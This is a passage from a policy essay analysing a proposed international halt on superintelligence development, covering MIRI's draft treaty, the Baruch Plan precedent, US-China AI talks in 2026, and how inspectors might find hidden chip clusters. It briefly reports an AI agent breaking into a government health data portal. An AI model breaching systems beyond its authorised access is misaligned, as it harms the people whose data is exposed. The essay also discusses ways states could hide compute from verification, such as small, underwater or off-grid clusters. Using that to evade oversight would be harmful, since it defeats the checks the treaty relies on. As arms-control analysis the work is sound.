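None of these cases closely resembles a strike between the United States and China. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, and their attackers were much stronger in the air. The record therefore probably understates the danger of preventive attacks between great powers. It may also understate how effective an early attack on AI would be, since a country that lost its most advanced chips might need years to replace them if nobody would sell it more.

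### Writing force into a treaty

MIRI's draft agreement explicitly allows the use of force. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy ASI in breach of the rules, or is about to. The target may be a company or a government, including one that never joined. The actions could include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres.

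Scher and colleagues allow force only when it is necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must keep harm to civilians low where practical, and may not use the action to annex territory or change a government. In a published statement, it must explain the action, name the activities and assets targeted, and specify what would end the action. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or once the member itself decides that the threat has passed.

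In return, other members promise not to treat a justified action as aggression or retaliate for it. The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds a member used unnecessary or excessive force, it can impose extra monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against that member.

The draft also gives members a quick way to raise suspicions before anyone resorts to force. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council agrees unanimously to a challenge inspection, the country must admit inspectors to the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that members will wait for a ruling before acting, but they accept that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

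They acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unstated. They state it because the agreement depends on deterrence, and a potential cheat is easier to deter if it knows what will happen. They particularly want to deter leaders who wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them. A written rule can also define when force is acceptable and when it must stop, whereas under MAIM each government would decide this for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, who favor MAIM, partly agree. They call a voluntary halt unrealistic and say that states will break treaties unless they are backed by a threat of force.

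Powell's condition suggests that such a clause could also make war more likely, because the promise not to retaliate reduces the losses from attacking. In the earlier example, where the shift is immediate, the two sides lose 30 points in total from a war, so only a shift of more than 30 points makes an attack certain. If the promise cut those losses to 15 points, a shift of 16 would be enough. Good inspections make war less likely, because they give members confidence that no rival is about to gain a sudden advantage. The net effect depends on whether inspections reduce the feared shift by more than the clause reduces the losses from attacking.

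The risk of acting on the clause would also depend on the target. A strike on a weak state that refused to join might carry little risk for the attacker. If the suspected cheat were the United States or China, the attacker's right to strike under the agreement would not protect it from nuclear retaliation, and a government willing to build ASI in secret would probably not feel bound by its promise not to respond. A nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. The clause's legal basis is also disputed. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about how far it permits force before an attack.

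Review after an attack is a weak check on the most powerful members. If the United States or China bombed a data centre in a third country and the other objected, the council's two leading members would be on opposite sides. Even before an attack, either power could use the unanimity requirement to block a challenge inspection of its own facilities. Its rival would then have to either trust it or act on intelligence that nobody else had checked.

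Requiring the council to approve force in advance would reduce hasty attacks, but either power could veto action against itself, and approval could take too long if breakout took only days. A better safeguard might be to allow military strikes, except in an emergency, only after inspectors have completed an inspection or been refused entry. An inspection would clear some innocent countries, and a refusal would be evidence that all other governments could see. The draft does not explicitly require this.

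Article XII would probably be safer than MAIM if the inspections worked, because members would have better evidence and fewer reasons to act alone. If the inspections failed, Article XII could be more dangerous, because governments would have the same poor evidence as before and a legal excuse to use force. Negotiators would therefore need to get the inspections running and gain some experience of how often they raise false alarms before the right to use force took effect.

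## The order of steps in an international agreement

The steps of any agreement between rivals have to happen in some order, and each government wants the other to disarm or open its facilities first. An agreement that would be safe for both sides once complete may therefore be unsafe for one of them halfway through. A government that expects to be the one at risk may refuse to start, or may attack before the agreement reaches that stage. This is a form of the commitment problem described by Fearon and Powell, because a half-finished agreement can shift power quickly.

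### Dividing an agreement into steps

Negotiators break agreements into stages to limit what either side can gain by stopping early. As a hypothetical example, suppose two governments must each give up secrets and equipment worth 100 to the other, and a completed agreement is worth 15 to each. If the first government gives up everything at once, the second can stop there and gain 100 instead of 15. The first should go ahead only if it is more than 87% sure that the other will follow. If they take turns in ten steps worth 10 each, neither can gain more than 10 by stopping early, so the second government does better to finish. The first then needs to be only 40% sure that it will.

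The size of the largest step matters more than the number of steps. If one step is worth 40 and cannot be divided, the government that benefits from it gains more by stopping there than by completing the agreement, however small the other steps are. Disclosing information is often hard to divide into smaller steps. A country can scrap its chips a thousand at a time, but once it has told a rival where its data centres are, it cannot take the information back.

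Small steps also take time. At the hypothetical 5% annual risk of catastrophe used earlier, ten six-month steps would carry a total risk of more than 20%, compared with about 14% for a three-year transition. Negotiators therefore have to weigh the danger of large steps against the risk added by a longer transition.

### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent is the American attempt in 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had seen the need for such control before anyone had tested a bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years, and thought that only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could provide security after that.

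Their thinking shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely designed. Under its plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs, with the plants spread among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, the others would see it happen and have plants of their own. According to the history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, with no immediate punishment.

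Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it harsher. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could escape by using its Security Council veto. Under his proposal, the authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium, which meant sending inspectors into the Soviet Union early. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

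Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, informed Washington that the Soviets proposed to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Gromyko's text allowed three months for the destruction. Governments would work out inspection afterwards, and the veto would stay.

| | American order | Soviet order |
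|---|---|---|
| What comes first | International control of uranium, with inspectors inside the Soviet Union | A ban on atomic bombs and the destruction of existing ones |
| What comes last | The United States gives up its bombs | Inspection and control |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States has its bombs and a better map of Soviet industry | The United States has no bombs, and the Soviet Union can build its own unobserved |

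Each government had proposed an order that was safe for itself and dangerous for the other. The United States was sending its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to balance a much larger Soviet army. The Soviet Union had no bomb, and secrecy about its factories and bases helped protect it from an American attack. Neither government did much to reassure the other. The United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb with the help of stolen American designs.

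In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union later moved some way towards the American position, offering in 1947 to accept periodic inspections of declared plants and proposing in 1948 that the ban and the control system take effect at the same time. However, a ban can begin on the day governments sign it, while a control system takes years to build, so in practice the Americans would still have disarmed first.

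The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* summarizes the Soviet complaint that the original offer demanded intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that America would eventually give up its weapons. Negotiations lasted until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body.

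A better order might not have saved the plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) reviewed the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other technologies and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support may be tenuous and cynical. The dispute over order suited cynics on both sides, because each government could make a generous-sounding offer that the other could not safely accept.

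Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that secrecy may do harm, that policymaking tends to look more like "muddling through" than grand strategy, and that attempts at cooperation may themselves be risky. AI leaves much less time for muddling through. The talks of 1946 lasted about as long as the lead that Bush and Conant had predicted, whereas Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at around six months in late 2025. But the smaller lead also makes matching concessions possible. In 1946 only one side had bombs to give up. The United States and China both have advanced AI and large data centres, so each could give up some in return for the other doing the same.

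The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, inspectors checked the lists in the first months, and both sides then destroyed the missiles over three years while the inspectors watched. Each country kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could have gained much by stopping halfway. Nuclear weapons would offer similar protection during an AI agreement, provided nobody had AI capable of disabling them.

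### Inspections that could help an attacker

Even well-matched steps may fail because of what inspectors learn. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its enemies can use the information against it. Often no level of inspection does both, which they say is why governments keep paying for weapons when they could agree to have fewer and keep the same balance. They find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They estimate that those three arms races account for almost 40% of all the world's arming in the past two centuries.

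Suppose we could rate inspections from 0 to 100 by how intrusive they are. If a government needs inspections of at least 60 to trust its rival, and the rival can safely accept no more than 40, they cannot reach a deal even if both want one. A deal would become possible if new technology made inspections at 40 reassuring enough, or if stronger defences let the rival safely accept 60.

States sometimes have good reason to fear inspectors, even if they are also cheating. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the forces that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq had long deceived the inspectors, but it was right that some of the information they gathered could help its enemies.

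An inspector checking whether an AI data centre was training a forbidden model could also discover weaknesses in its cooling and power supply, and physical access to the chips might give a spy a chance to steal the model itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes some protection. Inspectors would pass on only information relevant to the agreement, and each country could veto individual inspectors and refuse any challenge inspections beyond 20 a year.

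But another clause weakens this protection. It would require the agreement's technical body to give the United States and China everything it received or produced, including inspection results. The two countries would use this material in their own verification efforts, which would build on their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues are probably right that both powers would insist on checking compliance themselves. But the clause would also give each power details of the other's facilities and everyone else's. On Coe and Vaynman's argument, this makes the clause one of the hardest parts of the draft to accept.

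*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a way for governments to reveal such details gradually, designed with North Korea's nuclear sites in mind. A state would list all its sites at the start but encrypt each entry, so that nobody else could read the list and the state could not change it later. As the talks progressed, the state would unlock a few entries at a time, and inspectors would check those sites. If they found an unlisted site, the state could not claim to have declared it. The same method could protect the locations of less visible data centres, but it would not reveal any that a state had left off the list and managed to hide.

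### The six stages of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path to their agreement that starts with the United States and China and gradually adds other countries. They call it one hypothetical route, not a recommendation. It helps show where the risks lie, because each stage changes what the two powers know about each other and what they could do with that information.

Stage One begins with a joint declaration in which the American and Chinese leaders would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Each government would also start tracking chips and AI research, share some of its findings, and fund work on verification. Neither would concede much, and either could easily abandon its promises. If progress stopped here, the world would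 be about as dangerous as before, but a later attempt would have slightly better tools. The promise on cyberattacks might rule out some of the sabotage that MAIM depends on, since cutting the power to a data centre could also black out a city. Neither side could know in advance whether the other would keep that promise.

The information exchanged in Stage Two has more military value. Once a year, each government would confidentially tell the other about its most important AI systems, including their purpose and capabilities, the hardware they use, and the location and capacity of the data centres. Neither would share model weights or algorithms. They would also notify each other of major training runs and deployments, and their senior officials would have secure lines to each other. These measures are meant to stop either government from mistaking rapid progress for preparations to attack.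 The country with the more advanced AI would have more to reveal. Satellites can already find most large data centres, so their locations may be less sensitive than the timing of training runs, which a worried rival could use to estimate how long it had left to act.

Stage Two is probably the worst place to stop. Nothing would yet limit what anyone could build, but each side would know more about how close the race was and what it would have to destroy to end it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge usually leads competitors to take more risks. But it can also reassure them. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful. Disclosure is therefore most dangerous when the truth is alarming, for example when one country is about to automate AI research. Stage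 Two would be safer if each disclosure came with a temporary limit, so that a government announcing a large training run also accepted a cap on its size.

In Stage Three the two governments would negotiate the ban on large training runs, the monitoring of chips and the restrictions on research, and would test ways to check what chips are doing. They could run the first tests in small, purpose-built facilities, which would expose very little. The main danger is that companies might rush to train their most dangerous models before the ban. If the talks then collapsed, those models might already exist, and engineers who had helped design the inspections would know how to evade them. The governments would at least have a tested method of inspection, which could save time at the next attempt.

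The agreement would take effect in Stage Four, which requires the largest concessions. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Every member would move its large clusters of chips into monitored facilities, so a rival would know exactly what to attack. A country that complied fully would be at a disadvantage against one that hid a cluster, and that cluster would matter more as everyone else's computing power shrank. If the process stopped with only some countries' chips under control, the most cooperative countries would be the weakest.

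The withdrawal rules are meant to stop members from gaining by such a reversal. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. It therefore could not legally resume the race after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that these rules would be hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions.

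They also mention stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's monitored clusters. Both would be equally exposed, and neither would have to trust the other's promise to continue. But such a switch is also a weapon, and a government with a secret cluster would have a reason to use it first. Chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences might be safer, because a refusal to renew would disable them on a known date, leaving some time to settle the dispute. Another possibility is to put important AI facilities in third countries, which could confiscate them if their owner withdrew from the agreement.

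By Stage Five the halt would be in place, and governments would use the time to work on alignment and on preventing misuse, war and the concentration of power. They would have less to fear from a rival's early advantage and more from hidden projects and the regime itself. If this work never succeeded, the halt would continue, and so would whatever risk remained each year under it. Stage Six is the safe creation of superintelligence. The sequencing problem would then return, because the first country allowed to train a powerful model would regain an advantage that the others had given up. A joint project might avoid this, but its members would still have to agree on who controlled it.

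### Starting with national laws

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, puts the limits much earlier. In its first phase, countries would pass their own laws to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. They would prohibit especially dangerous work, such as using AI to improve AI without human control, and license the most powerful systems. The second phase would add a treaty and international institutions to keep the national limits from collapsing under rivalry between states. Humanity would wait until the third phase to build transformative AI, which would remain under human control.

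This order avoids the weakness of MIRI's second stage, in which rivals share information before anyone has accepted a limit. National laws would also create licensing offices and reporting duties, which inspectors would need later. Governments could act without revealing their data centres to anyone, and could repeal the laws if others did not follow.

But the country that legislated first would be taking a large step alone. Miotti and colleagues want all countries to act immediately, which would avoid this problem if they all did. If only the United States acted, it could soon lose its lead. Even if other governments passed laws too, they would have no reliable way of showing that they were following them. As a compromise, each country could pass a law that took effect only when its main rival passed an equivalent one. That would remove the risk of going first, but each government would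 still need some way of checking that the other enforced its law.

### American and Chinese steps in 2026

The two governments have so far taken only small steps. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands, and Scher and colleagues' Stage One builds on that agreement. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the next steps, from a summit in Washington in September 2026. The two governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

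The channel is useful only if governments themselves learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the trigger would likely be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had already breached a government health data portal there. A prompt warning could keep the victim's government from mistaking such a break-in for a deliberate attack. The channel is a sensible place to begin because a warning would reveal far less than a list of data centres, and the channel would remain useful even if the talks went no further.

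Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, was less hopeful. He thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. In his view, cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear whether that exchange took place. The main result to emerge was an agreement between Trump and Xi, which Bessent reported the next day, that humans should always be involved in military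 decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

This would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but there is little evidence of a firm commitment. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech report also asked whether a human would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding resembles the ban on certain uses of AI in Stage One, but without a joint declaration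 setting out what each side had promised.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them. The announcement was a change of tone for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. But on the day he met Xi, he also told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

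The two statements are compatible if Trump objects to global institutions but not to a bargain with China. The first three of MIRI's stages depend mainly on such a bargain. The fourth would require nearly every other country to accept limits and inspections, and the United States and China to help enforce them. An American government that accepted bilateral measures but rejected global ones could therefore stop at the second or third stage, having exchanged valuable information but without binding limits in place.

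American chip policy adds to the difficulty. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and that China opposed them. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, thought Washington wanted the two countries to manage risks together while the United States kept its technological advantage, according to the newspaper's *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). If he is right, the American position resembles the one Baruch presented in 1946, in which the leading country would make its concession last. The restrictions might still help a later agreement by making inspections easier, because chips are easier to track when fewer countries have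 them. Scher and colleagues recommend keeping chips concentrated for that reason. But the restrictions could also make China less willing to accept inspections.

China may not be in a hurry either. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese academic quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said that Xi's aim was to drag things out and keep talking. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could then put the understanding on military AI in writing and decide which incidents each side must report. Neither step would require inspectors or reveal the location of any data centre, and both would be useful even if the negotiations ended there.

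## Hidden projects and breakout time

An agreement to halt AI could be most dangerous when nearly everyone complies with it. A small secret project makes little difference during a race. Suppose two countries each use a million chips for AI development, and one of them hides another 20,000. The hidden chips add only 2% to its computing power. But if both countries then shut down their million chips, the hidden ones are the only chips still being used to develop more capable AI. A training run that took a million chips twelve days would take 20,000 chips about twenty months, but the cheating country could wait that long because nobody else would be trying.

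The honest country would also struggle to catch up, since its engineers would have moved to other work and its chips would be under inspection. Suspicion could end an agreement even if nobody had broken it. Scher and colleagues expect each power to suspect the other of hiding chips, and they warn that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project building ASI against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

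### How fast each side could rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, raised the same problem about nuclear disarmament. He thought it more useful to ask how many weapons a country could produce, and by when, than whether it "has" the bomb. The United States needed about five years to build its first two, but India, having already made nuclear weapons, might need a few weeks or less. No treaty could remove the knowledge of how to build them, and a government could hide enough plutonium for a bomb in a kitchen freezer. Schelling thought a responsible government would keep some hidden, because it would have to assume others were doing the same.

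If a major war then looked likely, every former nuclear power would rush to rearm. The first to succeed could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. Each government would foresee this and keep plans ready to rebuild its own weapons and attack everyone else's facilities. Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." The rivals might avoid this by agreeing to rearm together, up to a small deterrent force, under existing inspections.

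In a reply, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the great powers would never have disarmed unless relations between the United States and Russia had greatly improved. It also argued that governments would consider the costs before rebuilding their weapons, so they might resist the urge to strike first. This is a reasonable answer for disarmament that follows decades of better relations, but it is less reassuring about an AI halt, which governments might agree to in alarm while they still distrusted each other.

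AI differs from Schelling's case in two other ways. Countries that halted AI would still have their nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated could not dictate terms until its AI could overcome those weapons. But the second country to build ASI might gain nothing from it, whereas the second country to rearm with nuclear weapons would at least regain a deterrent.

### How long a cheat would need

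MIRI's draft tries to control breakout time with limits of 10^24 FLOP on training and 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Developers may add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that existed before the agreement. To stop people from splitting up a cluster on paper, the draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if they have very fast connections or work on the same task.

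The limit of 16 chips comes from a simple sum. At the low numerical precision that suits AI training, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run uses half of that, so

time in seconds = FLOP needed / (number of chips × 10^15)

Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while ten thousand would need about 28 hours.

Other proposals set the limit higher. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them and found that *A Narrow Path* would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit, and when governments would have registered clusters of each size under MIRI's timetable.

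| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 4 months | 300 years | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |

The timetable roughly matches the times in the second column, so governments would find most clusters at about the time those clusters could first break the 10^24 limit. The timetable is ambitious, and it doesn't fully agree with the draft's text, which gives members 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.

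Nobody knows how long it would take to build ASI, and these figures don't estimate it. The calculation also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before the final training run, which use a great deal of computing power. But a cheater could start from an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Sixteen chips could add the forbidden 10^23 FLOP to one of these in about 72 days, and 10,000 chips could do it in under three hours.

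*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers a warning early only if it comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. If the violator had 1,000 hidden chips and the limit were 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have less than two weeks to find the cluster, persuade other governments and get someone to act.

A government could also break the agreement openly, using chips that inspectors already know about. The withdrawal rules require 12 months' notice and the surrender of large clusters, but a government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could pass 10^24 FLOP within hours. The notice period works only if the country respects it or if others can disable the site quickly, by remote switch or by force.

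Scher and colleagues accept that leaving so many chips in existence makes breakout time short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Schelling's argument favours dismantling, since a long rearmament schedule gives everyone less reason to strike first. Dismantling might also be easier to add later, once governments had seen how well the inspections worked.

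### What better algorithms do to the sum

The table assumes today's algorithms. Scher and colleagues rely on a trend in which the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues for five years, the computing needed will fall by a factor of 243. Sixteen chips could then do the work of about 3,900 today, and the two-year training run would take three days. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to less than a tenth of one H100, a limit that would cover many gaming computers.

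The factor of three comes from a study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, and newer estimates differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of that period's improvements on small models. Earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000 times, but the paper could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. Most of the rest seemed to come from methods, above all the transformer, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. A gain of 100 times over eleven years works out to about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, 16 chips would do the work of about 120 after five years, which is much less alarming.

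Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, reached a far higher figure in a rough analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. He estimated that the computing needed to match an existing model was falling by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including gains from the later stages of training. Even at the lower rate, after two years 16 chips could match a model that had needed about 4,100. But some of this progress probably came from training on the outputs of stronger models, which helps a cheat catch up with the best existing AI but is less useful for going beyond it.

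The factor of three is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but the range is too wide to set a limit years in advance. All three estimates also cover years when thousands of people were free to look for better methods, and the draft would change that.

### The ban on research

The draft restricts research that advances general AI, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It also restricts methods of training a model across many small sites, which would make a hidden project easier to run. Scher and colleagues want the power to restrict entirely different approaches to AI as well, because these might need so little computing that limits on chips would be useless.

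Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that such a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, after five years 16 chips would do the work that at most 28 do today, instead of 3,900. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because ten times as many researchers rarely make discoveries ten times as fast. Still, the effectiveness of the limit on chips depends heavily on the limit on research.

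Much of the forbidden research would be very hard to detect. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A secret group would have more trouble learning which of its ideas were worth using, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Testing them at a larger scale would take more chips and increase the risk of discovery.

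Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. Governments could pay whistleblowers, place auditors in AI companies, use AI to review code, or set traps for researchers willing to join a secret project. He warns that some of these methods are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Many rely on the fact that few people have the necessary skills, an advantage that would disappear if AI systems did most of the research. Anyone can copy such a system, and it is harder to detect than a team of human experts.

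Nora Belrose, an AI researcher and critic of a halt, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that a pause would push this research underground or into countries with weaker rules. She also expected it to make alignment research worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on weak models. The draft lets its technical body exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but that doesn't fully answer her objections, since the same discovery can improve both safety and capability. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them better behaved and far more useful.

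In the United States, a research ban would also meet legal resistance. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Scher and colleagues also point to the export controls that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. That precedent supports their critics' case at least as well, because strong encryption spread around the world while the controls were in force.

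Scher and colleagues dislike the ban and say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they defend it as the only way to keep the rest of the agreement working. Their argument is convincing if algorithms improve by a factor of three or more each year. If progress on small clusters is closer to a factor of 1.5 a year, governments might do without most of the ban for the first few years and concentrate on finding chips.

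### How well inspectors could find hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: monitoring chips at declared sites, tracking newly made chips, and finding existing hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain manageable. Inspectors can switch off a declared site if they cannot tell what it is doing. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips and their components, so governments can track each new chip from the factory. Hidden chips are harder to find, and the difficulty grows quickly as clusters get smaller.

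A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks strange on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In the satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

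A government might be able to hide a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. By the table above, even 10,000 chips are enough to pass MIRI's training limit in about a day, and 100,000 could reach the limit in *A Narrow Path* in four months.

Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Some of the missing chips may belong to small firms. A million of them in one place would be hard to hide because they would use about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

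A smaller cluster could be easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. According to the study, the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state might run a secret site without using the public grid. The computing power chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the level at which satellites begin to miss data centres. The draft bans designing better chips partly for this reason.

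A state might also put its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible under demanding conditions. No single method would be enough to detect it, and inspectors would have their best chance during construction, which might be over before the agreement began.

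Because physical searches have these limits, most verification studies combine them with information from people and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden site. Inspectors could also compare a declared building with its plans to look for secret rooms. The paper warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters, which weakens any search for large ones. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still be useful even then. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's 2025 verification report includes satellites, aircraft, power monitoring and interviews among its methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, however, none of the eight proposals they compared,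 including these two, examines whether its methods would still work as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks.

The studies suggest that inspectors could now verify a halt only on very large training runs, though with some doubt about whether they would catch a determined state. MIRI's 16-chip limit is far too low for inspectors to enforce by searching from outside, as MIRI partly admits when it calls this "likely to be challenging". Enforcement would depend on sales records, domestic police and informers in every country, including those whose governments might be cheating.

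### Two earlier cases

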